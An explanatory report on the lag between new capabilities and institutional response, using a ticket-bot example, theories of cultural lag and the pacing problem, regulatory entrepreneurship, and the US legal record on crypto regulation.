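# The lag between the spread of new capabilities and institutional response, and what small groups gain from it

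## What the lag is and how it is measured

The lag between a new capability and the institutional response to it is the period when people can already do something new but the institutions that might restrain or copy them have not yet acted. Large companies and governments can use this period too, but it is of special interest for small groups, because a few people may be able to do something in it that they could not have done earlier, when the tool was out of reach, or later, when rules and competition have caught up. This report covers how long these periods last, what small groups have gained in them and how much they kept, and whether artificial intelligence makes them longer or shorter. Writers on technology and law have argued over the general problem for about a century, and they disagree partly because they measure the lag from different starting and ending points.

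Suppose three people write software that buys concert tickets the instant they go on sale, faster than any fan can click, and offer it as a service to anyone who wants to resell seats. A bank with a trading desk could have built such software years earlier. *Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from those who first had it to many others who can afford and operate it, and here it has reached three people. An *institutional response* is any act by a legislature, regulator, court, company or defender (whoever guards the system in question, such as the box office's engineers) that changes what users of the capability can do in practice. The *window* runs from the date when small groups can use the capability to the date when an institutional response takes effect on them. A minister's speech does not close the window unless somebody behaves differently as a result.

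*Retained advantage* is what the group still holds after the window closes, net of fines, refunds and lost business. Suppose the founders make $5 million during the window, then pay $1 million in fines and $1.5 million in refunds, and lose $500,000 because customers leave. Their retained advantage is $2 million, which is the figure to compare with what they would have had without the window, although newspapers tend to report the $5 million.

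### Three older ideas

The sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of *cultural lag* in the early 1920s. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds, so when tools and industry change, customs and laws suited to the old conditions persist for a time and fit the new ones badly. His main test case was the industrial accident. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue and prove that the employer had been negligent, and the employer could respond that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. These rules were tolerable on farms and in small workshops but worked badly around railways and steel mills, and the states eventually replaced them with workmen's compensation, which pays workers according to their injuries without a lawsuit over fault.

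Ogburn could date the end of this lag fairly well, to about 1915, because no state had a general compensation law in force before 1910 and 42 of the 48 had one by 1921. The beginning was much harder to date because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the early years. Ogburn inferred them from coal output, railway mileage and the number of men in industrial jobs, and put the start between 1850 and 1870. He estimated the lag at "about a half-century", though the dates allow anything from 45 to 65 years.

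The problem is that the starting point is a judgement about when the country should have acted, not an event. *Cultural lag* drew heavy criticism for this subjectivity, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, but it survived for decades because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. The critics had a point. Measuring from the first day that small groups can use a capability avoids the judgement, but the resulting number of months does not show whether anyone should have acted sooner.

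Institutions can have good reasons to wait before responding to a new technology. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the *dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life people could still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* argues that rushing to write rules at the first signs of a technology is a waste if the technology then fails. Some delay therefore gives institutions time to learn whether a technology will last and what harm it does. Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, and he proposed remedies that included keeping several technical options open, choosing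 designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with these remedies.

The *pacing problem* is the most recent and most pessimistic of the three ideas. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that science and technology are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. One of its examples is American air-quality law. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of increasingly strict duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. When the agency revised it in 1997, the schedule stopped making sense, so there was a gap even though a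 rule had existed the whole time. The book's introduction also connects the problem to Collingridge's second horn through "lock-in", in which lawmakers may be unable to prescribe even an obviously better alternative once other economic and technical systems have grown around a technology.

Adam Thierer, in an essay for The Bridge (2018), accepts that the lag exists but suggests that to people who favour innovation it looks more like a "pacing benefit", because old rules have less chance to hold new products back. Thierer still wants some oversight, mostly through standards, guidance and other informal tools.

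The claim that the lag is long is separate from the claim that the gap is widening. If a legislature always takes 40 months to pass a statute, the statute arrives two product generations late when products change every 20 months, and eight generations late when they change every five. The gap can therefore widen in product generations while the lag in months stays the same. Showing that it widens in any deeper sense would also require a standard of adequate regulation, and *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a survey of what nobody has yet measured about AI rules, found no agreed standard.

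### Dividing the lag

Economists met a similar timing problem in managing booms and recessions. *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, a Brookings paper on whether governments should actively try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman's division of the delay into three parts: from the need for action to recognition of the need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The same division works for technology if the first interval starts from an event that can be dated, because "need" raises Ogburn's difficulty again.

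The *recognition lag* is the time from a capability's first public demonstration to its first formal mention by an authority. The *response lag* runs from that mention to the first binding rule. The *enforcement lag* runs from that rule to its effect on behaviour.

In the ticket example, the service launches in month 0, which is also the first time anyone shows such software in public. The consumer-protection agency first comments on it in month 8. A statute against it binds in month 40, and the agency enforces the statute in month 55. The recognition lag is therefore 8 months, the response lag 32 and the enforcement lag 15. The length of the window depends on which event ends it. Suppose the founders need a year to build up their operation. Subtracting that year gives the *usable window* and makes the proportional difference between the possible lengths larger.

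| Event that stops the clock | Length of the window | Usable window after a 12-month build-up |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's first comment | 8 months | None |
| The statute becomes binding | 40 months | 28 months |
| The agency enforces the statute | 55 months | 43 months |

Each of these figures can be correct. If the agency's comment frightens the firm's bank into closing its account, the window lasts 8 months. Otherwise, it lasts 40 months for a firm that complies when the law takes effect and 55 months for one that carries on until the fines arrive. The same statute can therefore leave different groups with windows of different lengths, so a study that reports one figure per technology rests on an assumption about how the group behaves.

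The three lags add up to the window only because launch and first demonstration coincide in this example. If a university laboratory had shown the same software two years earlier, the recognition lag would be 32 months, but the window would be the same, because small groups could not have used the software in those two years. Some responses also don't need a new statute. Italy acted on ChatGPT about 120 days after its release, by the count in *Exploring Known Unknowns*, because its regulator could use existing data-protection powers. Where a new law is passed, courts may strike it down. Maryland enacted a limited compensation law in 1902 and Montana in 1909, and courts found both unconstitutional, so a measurement of Ogburn's lag that ended in 1902 would have ended too early.

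*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives a newer division of the lag into three parts. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement, and Liu focuses on how they affect work. The *observational lag* is the time until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. The *institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal of these changes to the start of a substantive response. The *distributive lag* is the time between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of support for the people affected.

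The observation lag is measured separately because an authority can discuss a technology without being able to observe its use. In Liu's warehouse example, mobile robots take over the carrying while people continue to pick, pack and check. Employment statistics show the same workers in the same occupation, although their tasks have changed. Robot counts, such as the 2024 worldwide figure of 177 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, help little because they do not show which tasks moved from people to machines. If an authority can see only a tenth of cases, responding to them quickly does not close the gap. Liu would therefore record the share of deployment that official reporting covers as well as the number of months.

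Liu's test for a substantive response requires more than a first formal mention but less than a binding rule. The lag ends when a formal regulatory or competition review opens, an enforceable obligation changes, an adjustment scheme is funded or material help is delivered. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. For the ticket firm, the comment in month 8 would not count, but a formal inquiry in month 15 would end Liu's institutional lag, 25 months before any statute bound the founders. That endpoint is reasonable for studying when government begins to respond, but too early for studying what the founders could still do. The distributive lag has no real counterpart in the other scheme. In this example, it might run until month 70, when fans who overpaid received refunds, long after the service had closed. Liu's paper proposes how to measure these intervals but does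 not yet measure any, and it describes its numerical thresholds for triggering a review as illustrative.

### Cases that have not finished

Suppose a researcher studying the ticket software stops collecting data in month 30. The agency has commented, so the recognition lag is complete at 8 months. There is no statute yet, so the response lag stands at 22 months and is still running, and the researcher cannot know that it will end at 32. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored* because observation ended before the event happened, so the true value lies to the right of the last recorded point on the time axis.

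Leaving these cases out makes the average lag look too short. Suppose three more invented services launch on the same day, and their statutes bind in months 12, 20 and 60. The true average time to a statute for all four services is 33 months. In month 30, only two cases are complete, and they average 16 months. Counting the other two as if they had ended in month 30 raises the average to 23, which is still 10 months too low. Both shortcuts understate the lag, and the error is worst for the newest technologies because most of their cases are still open.

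Methods from medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends, handle unfinished cases by using the partial information they provide. The data show that half of the services had no statute by month 30, but they don't show precisely how long those services will take to get one. They may get it in month 31 or never. Ogburn had similar cases. In January 1922 six states still had no compensation law in force, and data on the other 42 could not show how long those six would take. A collection of famous statutes is even worse, because it leaves out every technology that legislators never addressed.

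### How a window ends

In the cases so far, the window closed with a ban, which is the easiest ending to put a date on. After a ban, the founders keep whatever money is left after fines and refunds. A licence shuts out operators who cannot meet its conditions and protects those who can, so the permit may be worth more to an existing firm than everything it earned before. The legislature may also legalise the practice on the entrants' own terms. The founders then lose very little except their head start over larger companies, which had stayed out for fear of the law and can now enter. Some firms plan for this from the beginning. A business whose plan depends on changing the law that applies to it is engaged in *regulatory entrepreneurship*.

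The three founders' advantage could also end in two ways without legislation. The box offices might introduce identity checks, a technical defence that would defeat the software. Or the big resale agencies might buy the same software, and then the founders would no longer get the good seats by doing exactly what they did before.

Legislation doesn't record these endings, so a data set built from it can overstate how long the window lasted. If the box offices' engineers block the software in month 14 and a statute follows in month 40, the window lasted 14 months, but the data set would record 40. Dating the end from the defence can understate the length, since a defence may work at large venues and fail at small ones, leaving part of the window open for anyone content with smaller concerts.

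### Who counts as small

A *small group* is a person, a team or a young firm with far fewer people and resources than the incumbents or authorities it faces. Because the definition is relative, a group's status can change over time. Kaal observes in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* that start-ups are usually the companies that challenge existing rules. A venture-funded start-up is a small group at launch but may not be one three years later. By month 36 the ticket firm could have 900 employees, a lobbyist in every capital it sells in, and a legal budget larger than the agency's. The statute is still four months from binding at that point, so the firm would be a large company for the last part of the window. Crediting all of its gains to a small group would badly overstate what a small group can do.

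Headcount alone can make a group look weaker than it is. Three people working for a foreign intelligence service have that service's money and computers behind them, so they are not a small group. Whether a group is small also depends on the institution it is compared with. A start-up may be tiny beside the national ticket agencies but enormous beside a city licensing office with a staff of five. If it wins against the licensing office, that is poor evidence of what weak groups can do to strong institutions.

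## Why institutions respond late and when a small group can profit

In the ticket example, the agency took 8 months to comment on the software, and the legislature took another 32 to put a binding statute in place. Most causes of such delays are obstacles in the political process, but one is a sound reason to wait. The cause affects how long the three founders' opportunity lasts and how much they can keep when it ends.

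### Causes of delay

When a technology is new, nobody knows which harms it will cause. A 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, quotes the philosopher Paul Virilio's remark that to invent the ship is to invent the shipwreck. Every new technology brings new possible accidents, but only some of them happen, so a legislature that wrote a rule against each one would write many useless rules. Even when there is evidence of harm, people may agree that something is wrong and still disagree about the remedy; the post's example is social media.

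Several authorities may also have a claim to regulate the same technology. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, an article by two law professors (Barry and Pollman, 2016), recounts a story from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A lawyer had advised that the law could treat bitcoin as a currency, a commodity and a security all at once. "Regulators will fight over who, exactly, gets to regulate it," the lawyer said, and the investors' job was to sneak through in the meantime. The story shows that investors counted on a delay, but not how long it lasted. Overlap can also hurt an entrant, since any one of the three agencies may decide to act alone.

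New laws then have to get past many people who can block them. Federal Express, an air-freight company that started in 1971, wanted Congress to deregulate air cargo. The chair of the House aviation subcommittee, whose district contained the headquarters of Federal Express's largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, blocked its early attempts. Congress passed the law in 1977, after Flying Tiger had changed sides. Federal Express also had an ally in Alfred Kahn, the head of its regulator, which Barry and Pollman regard as rare luck. The same obstacles also make it hard to ban something that is already legal. If no law forbids ticket software, one friendly committee chair may be enough to keep it legal.

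Finally, the people who benefit from the present arrangement lobby to keep it. Suppose a rule is worth $1 million a year to each of ten firms and costs two million customers $10 each. The customers lose twice as much as the firms gain, but no customer will lobby over $10. Many American states protect independent car dealers by forbidding carmakers to sell directly to the public. These laws survived for more than fifty years despite several attempts by the big manufacturers to weaken them. In the 2011–12 election cycle, car dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates, while Tesla, which wanted to sell its cars directly, gave $500.

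Lobbying can lengthen or shorten a window. Established firms that lose business to an entrant will press for a quick response, while the entrant and its customers will press for none. In the ticket example, the resale agencies that buy the founders' service might well be better organised than the fans who overpay.

### When waiting is the better choice

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that waiting is often the right response to a widening gap between technology and law. The argument uses the concept of a *real option* from finance. A company that may build a factory next year, but doesn't have to, holds a valuable option because it can first see whether demand appears. Building now uses up that option. A regulator can likewise act now or decide later, and a premature rule gives up the chance to learn.

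The comparison depends on three features that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in most investment decisions: the cost is at least partly irreversible, the reward is uncertain, and the investor can postpone the decision. The Technology Liberation Front post applies all three to regulation. Regulation is hard to reverse because legislatures rarely repeal rules, and even after a repeal the industry may not return to what it was.

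A legislature can do better by waiting even when a rule is worth passing now, as an example with invented numbers shows. The rule would cost an industry $40 million, which nobody could recover after a repeal. There is an even chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the rule would prevent $100 million of harm, $20 million of it in the first year. Passing the rule now is worth $10 million on average (half of $100 million, minus $40 million). If the legislature waits a year, learns whether the technology is harmful, and passes the rule only if it is, the average value is $20 million (half of the difference between $80 million and $40 million).

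The result reverses if more than $40 million of the harm falls in the first year. Irreversibility can therefore favor either waiting or acting early. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats damage to ecosystems and sunk investments as two cases of the same problem. Waiting too long to protect a wetland eliminates an option, just as committing to an investment does. Unlike most investments, passing a law can also produce information about its effects. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004), a formal model of the best time to legislate, includes this kind of learning as an extension.

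Waiting makes sense only if the legislature also learns something from it. If nobody collects evidence during the year in the example, the legislature faces the same even odds at the end, but $20 million of harm that the rule might have prevented has already occurred, and the rule's average value has fallen from $10 million to zero. A practical test for telling a reasoned wait from ordinary delay is therefore whether the authority is measuring anything. An agency that can see only a tenth of cases will learn little by waiting.

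Few regulators seem to calculate option value, so careful thought about it probably doesn't explain most delays. Analysts have applied real options to regulation only sporadically, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, although draft guidance for American federal agencies suggested the method for cases where irreversibility matters, such as endangered species.

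Rinehart also argues that existing rules still regulate a technology while legislators wait to pass a new statute. For AI, Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the American federal level, in addition to consumer-protection law and the power to recall products. Critics reply that the risks are too high and the pace too fast to wait. Rinehart answers that the existing tools are strong and that speculative risks should be handled by federal law, not hurried state bills. That answer is persuasive for familiar harms such as fraud, but weaker for irreversible harm, where the arithmetic above supports acting early. The number of documents also does not show that any of them would stop a particular group of three people.

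### Businesses that plan to change the law

Some entrants set out to change the law rather than just hope for a long delay, a strategy that Barry and Pollman named *regulatory entrepreneurship*. They start a business that the law forbids, obstructs or does not clearly allow, and plan to resolve the legal problem later. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal, as when carmakers resist stricter fuel standards. Regulatory entrepreneurs don't necessarily need a new statute, because a believable promise not to enforce the old one is just as profitable.

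The founders begin in a legal grey area, or create one. A broadly worded rule may seem to forbid their business, but they can argue that officials could not have meant to cover something that did not exist when they wrote the rule. This argument is useful even if it is wrong, because the company can operate while others dispute it.

The company then grows, at a loss if necessary, until a ban would anger too many people. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, explained that before the law could stop Airbnb, the home-rental company, hotels would have to notice the threat and officials would have to debate, amend, pass and enforce the law. By then, he said, Airbnb would be an established business with the public on its side. DraftKings and FanDuel, which run fantasy-sports contests for money, each spent more than $100 million on television advertising before New York's attorney general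 ordered them to stop operating in the state in November 2015. DraftKings replied that it had over half a million customers there, and both companies went to court and kept operating.

The customers can then become a political force. When San Francisco voted in 2015 on a measure to restrict short-term rentals, Airbnb ran an $8.4 million campaign against it, in which over 2,000 volunteers knocked on more than 285,000 doors. Its advertisements showed residents who rented out rooms to pay for childcare or support elderly parents. The measure lost by 10 points. Uber is the best-known user of these methods. Most of the companies also hire conventional lobbyists, and Tesla spent over half a million dollars a year on them in Texas alone.

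Barry and Pollman identify several conditions that favour the strategy. Having money helps, because the company can pay lobbyists and survive years of losses. The business has to *scale*, meaning that it can add customers quickly and cheaply. Software companies can do this, but advertising agencies can't because they do custom work for each client. The business also needs frequent contact with its users, and it helps to know where they live so that each can write to the right representative. Mass appeal matters too, ideally among both high earners and poorer people, because American policy changes most readily when high earners support the change, while poorer users come across as more sympathetic in advertisements.

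Whether a small group can profit also depends on the law it would be breaking. Companies can tolerate fines but not prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, so mobile-payment companies have been more cautious. State and local laws are easier to challenge than national ones, partly because politics there is cheaper. Candidates for mayor of New York had raised about $35 million two months before the 2013 election, while spending on the 2012 federal elections came to about $7 billion. A company can also choose which cities to try first and survive losing in some of them.

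Elected officials are easier to pressure than judges, and Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) that the whole strategy depends on this. A competitor with the right to sue will not care how many people like the defendant. Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, were popular but went bankrupt after copyright owners beat them in federal court. Kang is otherwise fairly favourable to regulatory entrepreneurs because they force governments to reconsider old rules in public, but notes that the public may side with the rules. Electric-scooter companies tried something similar and did not win the support they needed.

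These accounts are much better at explaining how the strategy works than at showing how often it succeeds. Barry and Pollman discuss failures as well as successes, but nearly all their cases are famous companies. A founder who tried the same thing in one town and gave up after the first official letter would not appear among them, so the odds of success can't be estimated from these cases.

### Room for a group that stays small

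Nearly every condition on the list is a condition for becoming large. In 2015 Airbnb expected to lose $150 million that year and to make no profit before 2020. DraftKings and FanDuel were each valued at close to $1 billion, though neither had ever made a profit. A small group can start with this strategy, but it has to become large for the strategy to work, because three people with a few hundred customers cannot threaten a mayor with angry voters.

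Scale is also harder to reach than the famous cases suggest. A platform that introduces customers to hairdressers may lose both after the first haircut, because they can arrange the next one themselves. Airbnb mostly avoids this because travellers keep going to different places. Money does not guarantee success either. ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana and allowed only the group's backers to grow it, but voters rejected it.

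A group that stays small might let a larger company fight for a new law and then use it. Whether this works depends on the law's wording, and the company that pays for the fight has good reason to keep the benefit for itself. Tesla won the right to sell directly in New Jersey through a law that covers only makers of zero-emission vehicles licensed by the state before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. A similarly worded law that Tesla won in Washington State did nothing for Elio Motors, a young company planning a $6,800 petrol car. The air-cargo law of 1977 gave existing carriers a year to enter new markets without competition.

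The other option is to earn money before institutions respond and then stop. The group doesn't need to be popular, and obscurity may even help, since an agency with limited staff will usually pursue the largest offender first. But the group gives up the chance of a permanent legal business, so it has to make all its profit before the response arrives.

### Gaps that nobody sought

Windows can also open without anyone planning them. Every regulator has to decide whom to license, inspect and fine. Those decisions usually follow the way an industry is organised at the time, and a new kind of business may not fit them. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) calls this mismatch *policy disruption*. For example, everyone may agree that a rented room needs a safe way out in a fire. A fire inspector can easily visit a 500-room hotel with full-time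 staff, but it is much harder to inspect the spare room of a homeowner who lets it for ten days a year and works the same hours as the inspector.

A business can ruin its competitors without causing any such mismatch. Netflix badly hurt Blockbuster's video shops by posting DVDs to customers, but it raised no new questions for copyright law. It also raised fewer questions for land-use planners than Blockbuster had, because Netflix had no shops.

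Biber and colleagues distinguish four kinds of policy disruption. In an *end-run*, the familiar grey-area case, a company claims that its new methods put it outside the rules for its competitors. In an *exemption*, a business clearly fits an exception that lawmakers wrote for something much smaller. American fair-housing law, for instance, exempts some people who rent out rooms in their own homes. That exception probably seemed minor when owners found tenants through newspaper advertisements, but Airbnb greatly enlarged the market that the exception covers.

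In a *gap*, no existing rule covers the activity, as with early advertising that used people's search histories. In a *solution*, existing rules obstruct a business that would reduce the harm those rules were meant to control. For example, if a state commission must approve each homeowner's contract to finance solar panels through an outside company, very few of these homeowners will install them. Small groups have no opportunity to profit in this case until somebody changes the rule.

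The distinction affects how long a window lasts and how much a group can keep of what it gains. A regulator may be able to answer an end-run with its existing powers and fine the company for its conduct in the meantime. Exemptions and gaps are likely to take longer to close, because an exemption requires an amendment and a gap requires a new rule or a bold reading of an old one. Until then the conduct is lawful, so a small group in a gap does not need many users to defend it and would not normally owe fines when the rule comes. Biber and colleagues do not count how often each kind occurs, and one company can fit several kinds, as Airbnb does.

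### A model of the usable window

A simple model can put these pieces together. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Measure every time in months from the capability's first public demonstration. Let *D* be the time until small groups have access to it, *S* the further time a group needs to build up its operation, and *R* the time until an effective response. Then:

usable window = R − D − S

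| Case | R | D | S | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow build-up, slow response | 36 | 6 | 12 | 18 months |
| Fast build-up, slow response | 36 | 6 | 2 | 28 months |
| Fast build-up, fast response | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 months |
| Slow build-up, fast response | 12 | 6 | 12 | None |

Cutting the build-up from 12 months to 2 adds 10 months to the usable window, but cutting the response time from 36 months to 12 removes 24. With *R* at 12, a group that needs six months or more to get ready has no usable window, while one that needs two months still has four. Defenders can use *D* to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls a similar interval for AI an adaptation buffer.

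The formula assumes that the group cannot prepare before it has access and that its behaviour does not affect *R*. But a group may hire people and find customers in advance, which lengthens its usable window, or grow so fast that regulators notice it early, which shortens the window.

Whether entry pays also depends on costs and penalties. Suppose the group earns $50,000 for each usable month, spends $200,000 building up, and has a 30% chance of a $1 million penalty. Its expected costs are $500,000, so it needs a usable window of 10 months to break even. It would expect to make $400,000 from the 18-month window and $900,000 from the 28-month one, but to lose $300,000 in the 4-month one.

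Making the penalty certain raises the break-even point to 24 months. The group would then stay out of the 18-month window, although the 28-month one would still be worth $200,000. If existing rules don't cover the activity, there may be no penalty. Suppose faster tools have also reduced the setup cost to $50,000. Then even the 4-month window is worth $150,000, and the group breaks even after one month.

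The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. If expected fines exceed $50,000 for every month of operation, the group cannot profit however long the window lasts. But a fine on a company cannot take more than the company has, unless the law can also reach its owners. Wong made a similar point about minor offences, for which a start-up's officers risk little except the time they have put into the company. Prison differs from a fine because revenue cannot offset it.

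For a regulatory entrepreneur, the expected return includes one more term, which is the chance that the business becomes legal multiplied by what it would then be worth. Airbnb was losing money every month, so a longer window alone would only have increased its losses. Investing in it made sense because of what the company might be worth afterwards. A one-in-ten chance of a legal business worth $100 million adds $10 million to the expected return, far more than anything in the examples above. This term is close to zero for a group that stays small, so the group has to recover its costs before the window closes.

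### Speed and gap

Institutions do not necessarily fall further behind when technology changes faster than they can respond, though the model may suggest that they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a capability–control gap as what AI systems can do minus what developers and institutions can control. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. The time between changes does not measure this gap, because it leaves out how large each change is.

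Suppose that capability rises by one point every 3 months, and that each institutional response takes 12 months and adds five points of control. Over a year, capability rises by four points and control by five, so the gap narrows even though each response takes four times as long as each rise in capability. If capability instead jumps by ten points every 24 months, and each response takes 12 months and adds three points, the gap widens by four points over two years, even though each response takes half as long as the interval between jumps.

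The starting position matters too. If control begins ten points ahead and loses two points a year, the margin lasts five years. A gap that never changes may already be too wide, so whether it is growing or shrinking does not by itself show whether anyone is safe. Existing rules can also cover changes in advance. A law against buying tickets with automated software would still apply if the software became ten times faster, and monthly releases would not create new periods when using it was legal. The founders could still profit if nobody enforced the law.

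Sienicki and Sienicki offer no measurements, and they admit that capability and control have no common scale. An overall score could also hide a serious weakness in one area behind improvements in others. Their argument is useful mainly as a check on the inference that the gap is widening because new models appear often and legislation is slow. Supporting that inference would require knowing which of the new models let people do something that existing rules and defences fail to stop.

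### The objection from technological determinism

A more basic objection, from the Technology Liberation Front post, is that the pacing problem assumes *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and acts on society from outside. The post argues that technology could run ahead of society only if this were true. In fact, people make technologies for their own purposes. Apple built the iPhone on the success of the iPod to sell more devices, and customers queued for days because they wanted one. The post also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast it adopts new technologies. If he is right, technology cannot spread faster than society can absorb it.

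The objection is a good response to the popular picture in which technology grows exponentially by itself and law follows slowly. Biber and colleagues describe a history that doesn't fit either view very well. Around 1900, American cities licensed many small, competing electricity companies. Alternating current and large generators then made it possible to supply a whole city from a few plants, and Samuel Insull used these technologies and aggressive takeovers to build a near-monopoly in Chicago. The new monopolies led to demands for new regulation, which then shaped and strengthened the large utilities. Technology, business and law influenced one another throughout, but there were still periods when the rules did not match the industry.

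A lag therefore requires only that different people adapt at different speeds, not that determinism is true. These differences are easy to miss when we talk about "society" as a whole. The customers who queued for the iPhone had adapted to it before any legislature considered how it might affect privacy. Hanson's limit applies to adoption across a whole society, but a window exists if even a few people can use a capability before the authorities can respond. The three ticket founders could be years ahead of their legislature while society, on average, was adapting well.

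## The legal record of crypto, ride-hailing and online political advertising

Events in the ticket example followed a convenient order: launch, comment, statute, fine. Events in crypto, ride-hailing and online political advertising did not follow that order. The rule that first bound American bitcoin exchanges predated any agency's public guidance on bitcoin. Californian officials fined the ride-hailing companies before writing any rules for them. The American election regulator covered the internet in 1995, excluded most of it in 2002 and brought part of it back in 2006. Each lag can still be measured roughly, to within about a month, but the result depends heavily on which event counts as the rule.

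### Crypto markets

Bitcoin is electronic money with no issuer. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, started the network on 3 January 2009. The software was free and ran on a home computer, so small groups could use it almost from the start.

FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, issued guidance on virtual currencies on 18 March 2013, 50 months after bitcoin's launch. The guidance does not contain the word "bitcoin", but its category of "de-centralized" currencies with no administrator clearly covers it. The guidance defines a *user* as someone who gets virtual currency and spends it on goods or services. An *exchanger* trades it for dollars or other virtual currency as a business, and an *administrator* issues a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators are normally money transmitters, like a shop that wires cash abroad,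 and must register, keep records and report to the government. Users have none of these duties. Somebody who mined bitcoins (created them by computation) was therefore a user if they bought a sofa with them, but a money transmitter if they sold them for dollars. FinCEN softened its position on selling mined bitcoins in a ruling in January 2014.

FinCEN wrote no new rule for virtual currency. Its regulations already defined money transmission to include passing on "other value that substitutes for currency". It had last revised the definition in July 2011 and regarded the core as older. The response lag is therefore zero, or minus 20 months if the 2011 revision is counted as the response. A person who opened a bitcoin exchange in 2012 was probably breaking the rule already, although no official had yet explained that it applied.

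The 50-month recognition lag depends on which document counts as recognition. In June 2011 Senators Charles Schumer and Joe Manchin wrote to the Justice Department asking it to act against Silk Road, an online drug market that took payment in bitcoin. Using their letter would cut the lag to 29 months. The FBI wrote an internal assessment of bitcoin in April 2012, which leaked, and using that date would make the lag 39 months. For a founder, the guidance is probably the better date, because it was the first of the three documents to set out what an exchange had to do.

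The date of first enforcement is also debatable. In May 2013, two months after the guidance, federal agents seized an American account belonging to Mt. Gox, then the largest bitcoin exchange, on the ground that the exchange had not registered. FinCEN brought its own first civil action against a virtual currency exchanger on 5 May 2015, 26 months after the guidance (FinCEN 2015). It acted against Ripple Labs, a San Francisco company that had sold its currency, XRP, without registering and without adequate checks against money laundering. A subsidiary set up in July 2013 took over sales and also failed to run proper checks.

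Ripple agreed to pay a $700,000 penalty, review three years of past transactions for suspicious activity, hire outside auditors every two years up to 2020, and add monitoring to the Ripple protocol itself. XRP was by then the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value. During the two-year enforcement lag, Ripple had grown too large to be called small in any ordinary sense.

At first, regulators mostly claimed their own parts of bitcoin, although Marc Andreessen's lawyer had predicted that they would fight over it. On 17 September 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American derivatives markets, held that bitcoin and other virtual currencies are commodities (CFTC, 2015). The holding was part of an order against Coinflip, a small firm whose website, Derivabit, connected buyers and sellers of bitcoin options.

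Coinflip ran the site from about March to at least August 2014. The CFTC's order came 18 months after the site opened and a year after the last month of operation it records. It held the company and its chief executive liable for the violations and required both to stop, though the CFTC's announcement mentions no fine. The options rules had applied to the firm throughout, but a group that needed only six months of business could have finished before the CFTC completed its case.

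In a *token sale*, a project raises money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. Mastercoin's sale in July 2013 is usually counted as the first. The best-known early case was The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code instead of a company's management, which sold its tokens in spring 2016. On 25 July 2017 the SEC (2017), the American securities regulator, published a report concluding that The DAO's tokens were securities, so anyone selling such tokens had to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The report came 48 months after Mastercoin's sale and 15 months after The DAO's. The SEC decided not to bring charges and presented the report as a caution to the industry.

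The SEC again relied on old law. It applied the *Howey test*, from a 1946 Supreme Court decision, under which an investment contract is a scheme where people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. It had already used its fraud powers in July 2013, when it sued the operator of a bitcoin Ponzi scheme. After the report it moved quickly, bringing its first fraud case over token sales in September 2017. In December it settled with Munchee, a Californian company with a restaurant-review app, which had stopped its sale soon after SEC staff contacted it and returned the money to about 40 buyers. Munchee is one of the few cases where the legal record shows a small group changing course because of an official response, though many other issuers had read the same report and gone ahead with their sales.

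For several years the SEC mostly applied the Howey test in enforcement actions. Critics, including SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, wanted tailored rules instead, and opponents called the practice "regulation by enforcement". Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, petitioned for rules in July 2022. The critics' complaint was reasonable for tokens resold between strangers, because courts and regulators disagreed over how the test applied to those sales. A founder whose tokens were resold this way could know that a law existed without knowing whether it covered the business. Uncertainty about the law was a much weaker excuse for someone who sold tokens by promising to build something and make the buyers rich.

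The policy changed in 2025, but the agencies kept using their existing powers and needed no new act of Congress. Uyeda, as acting chairman of the SEC, set up a task force that January, and in July a presidential working group recommended that the SEC and CFTC clarify the rules under their existing authority. This led to SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which took effect on 23 March 2026, 104 months after the DAO report. It sorts crypto assets into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and securities, and explains how a token that is not itself a security can be sold under an investment contract and later separate from it, for example once the issuer has done what it promised.

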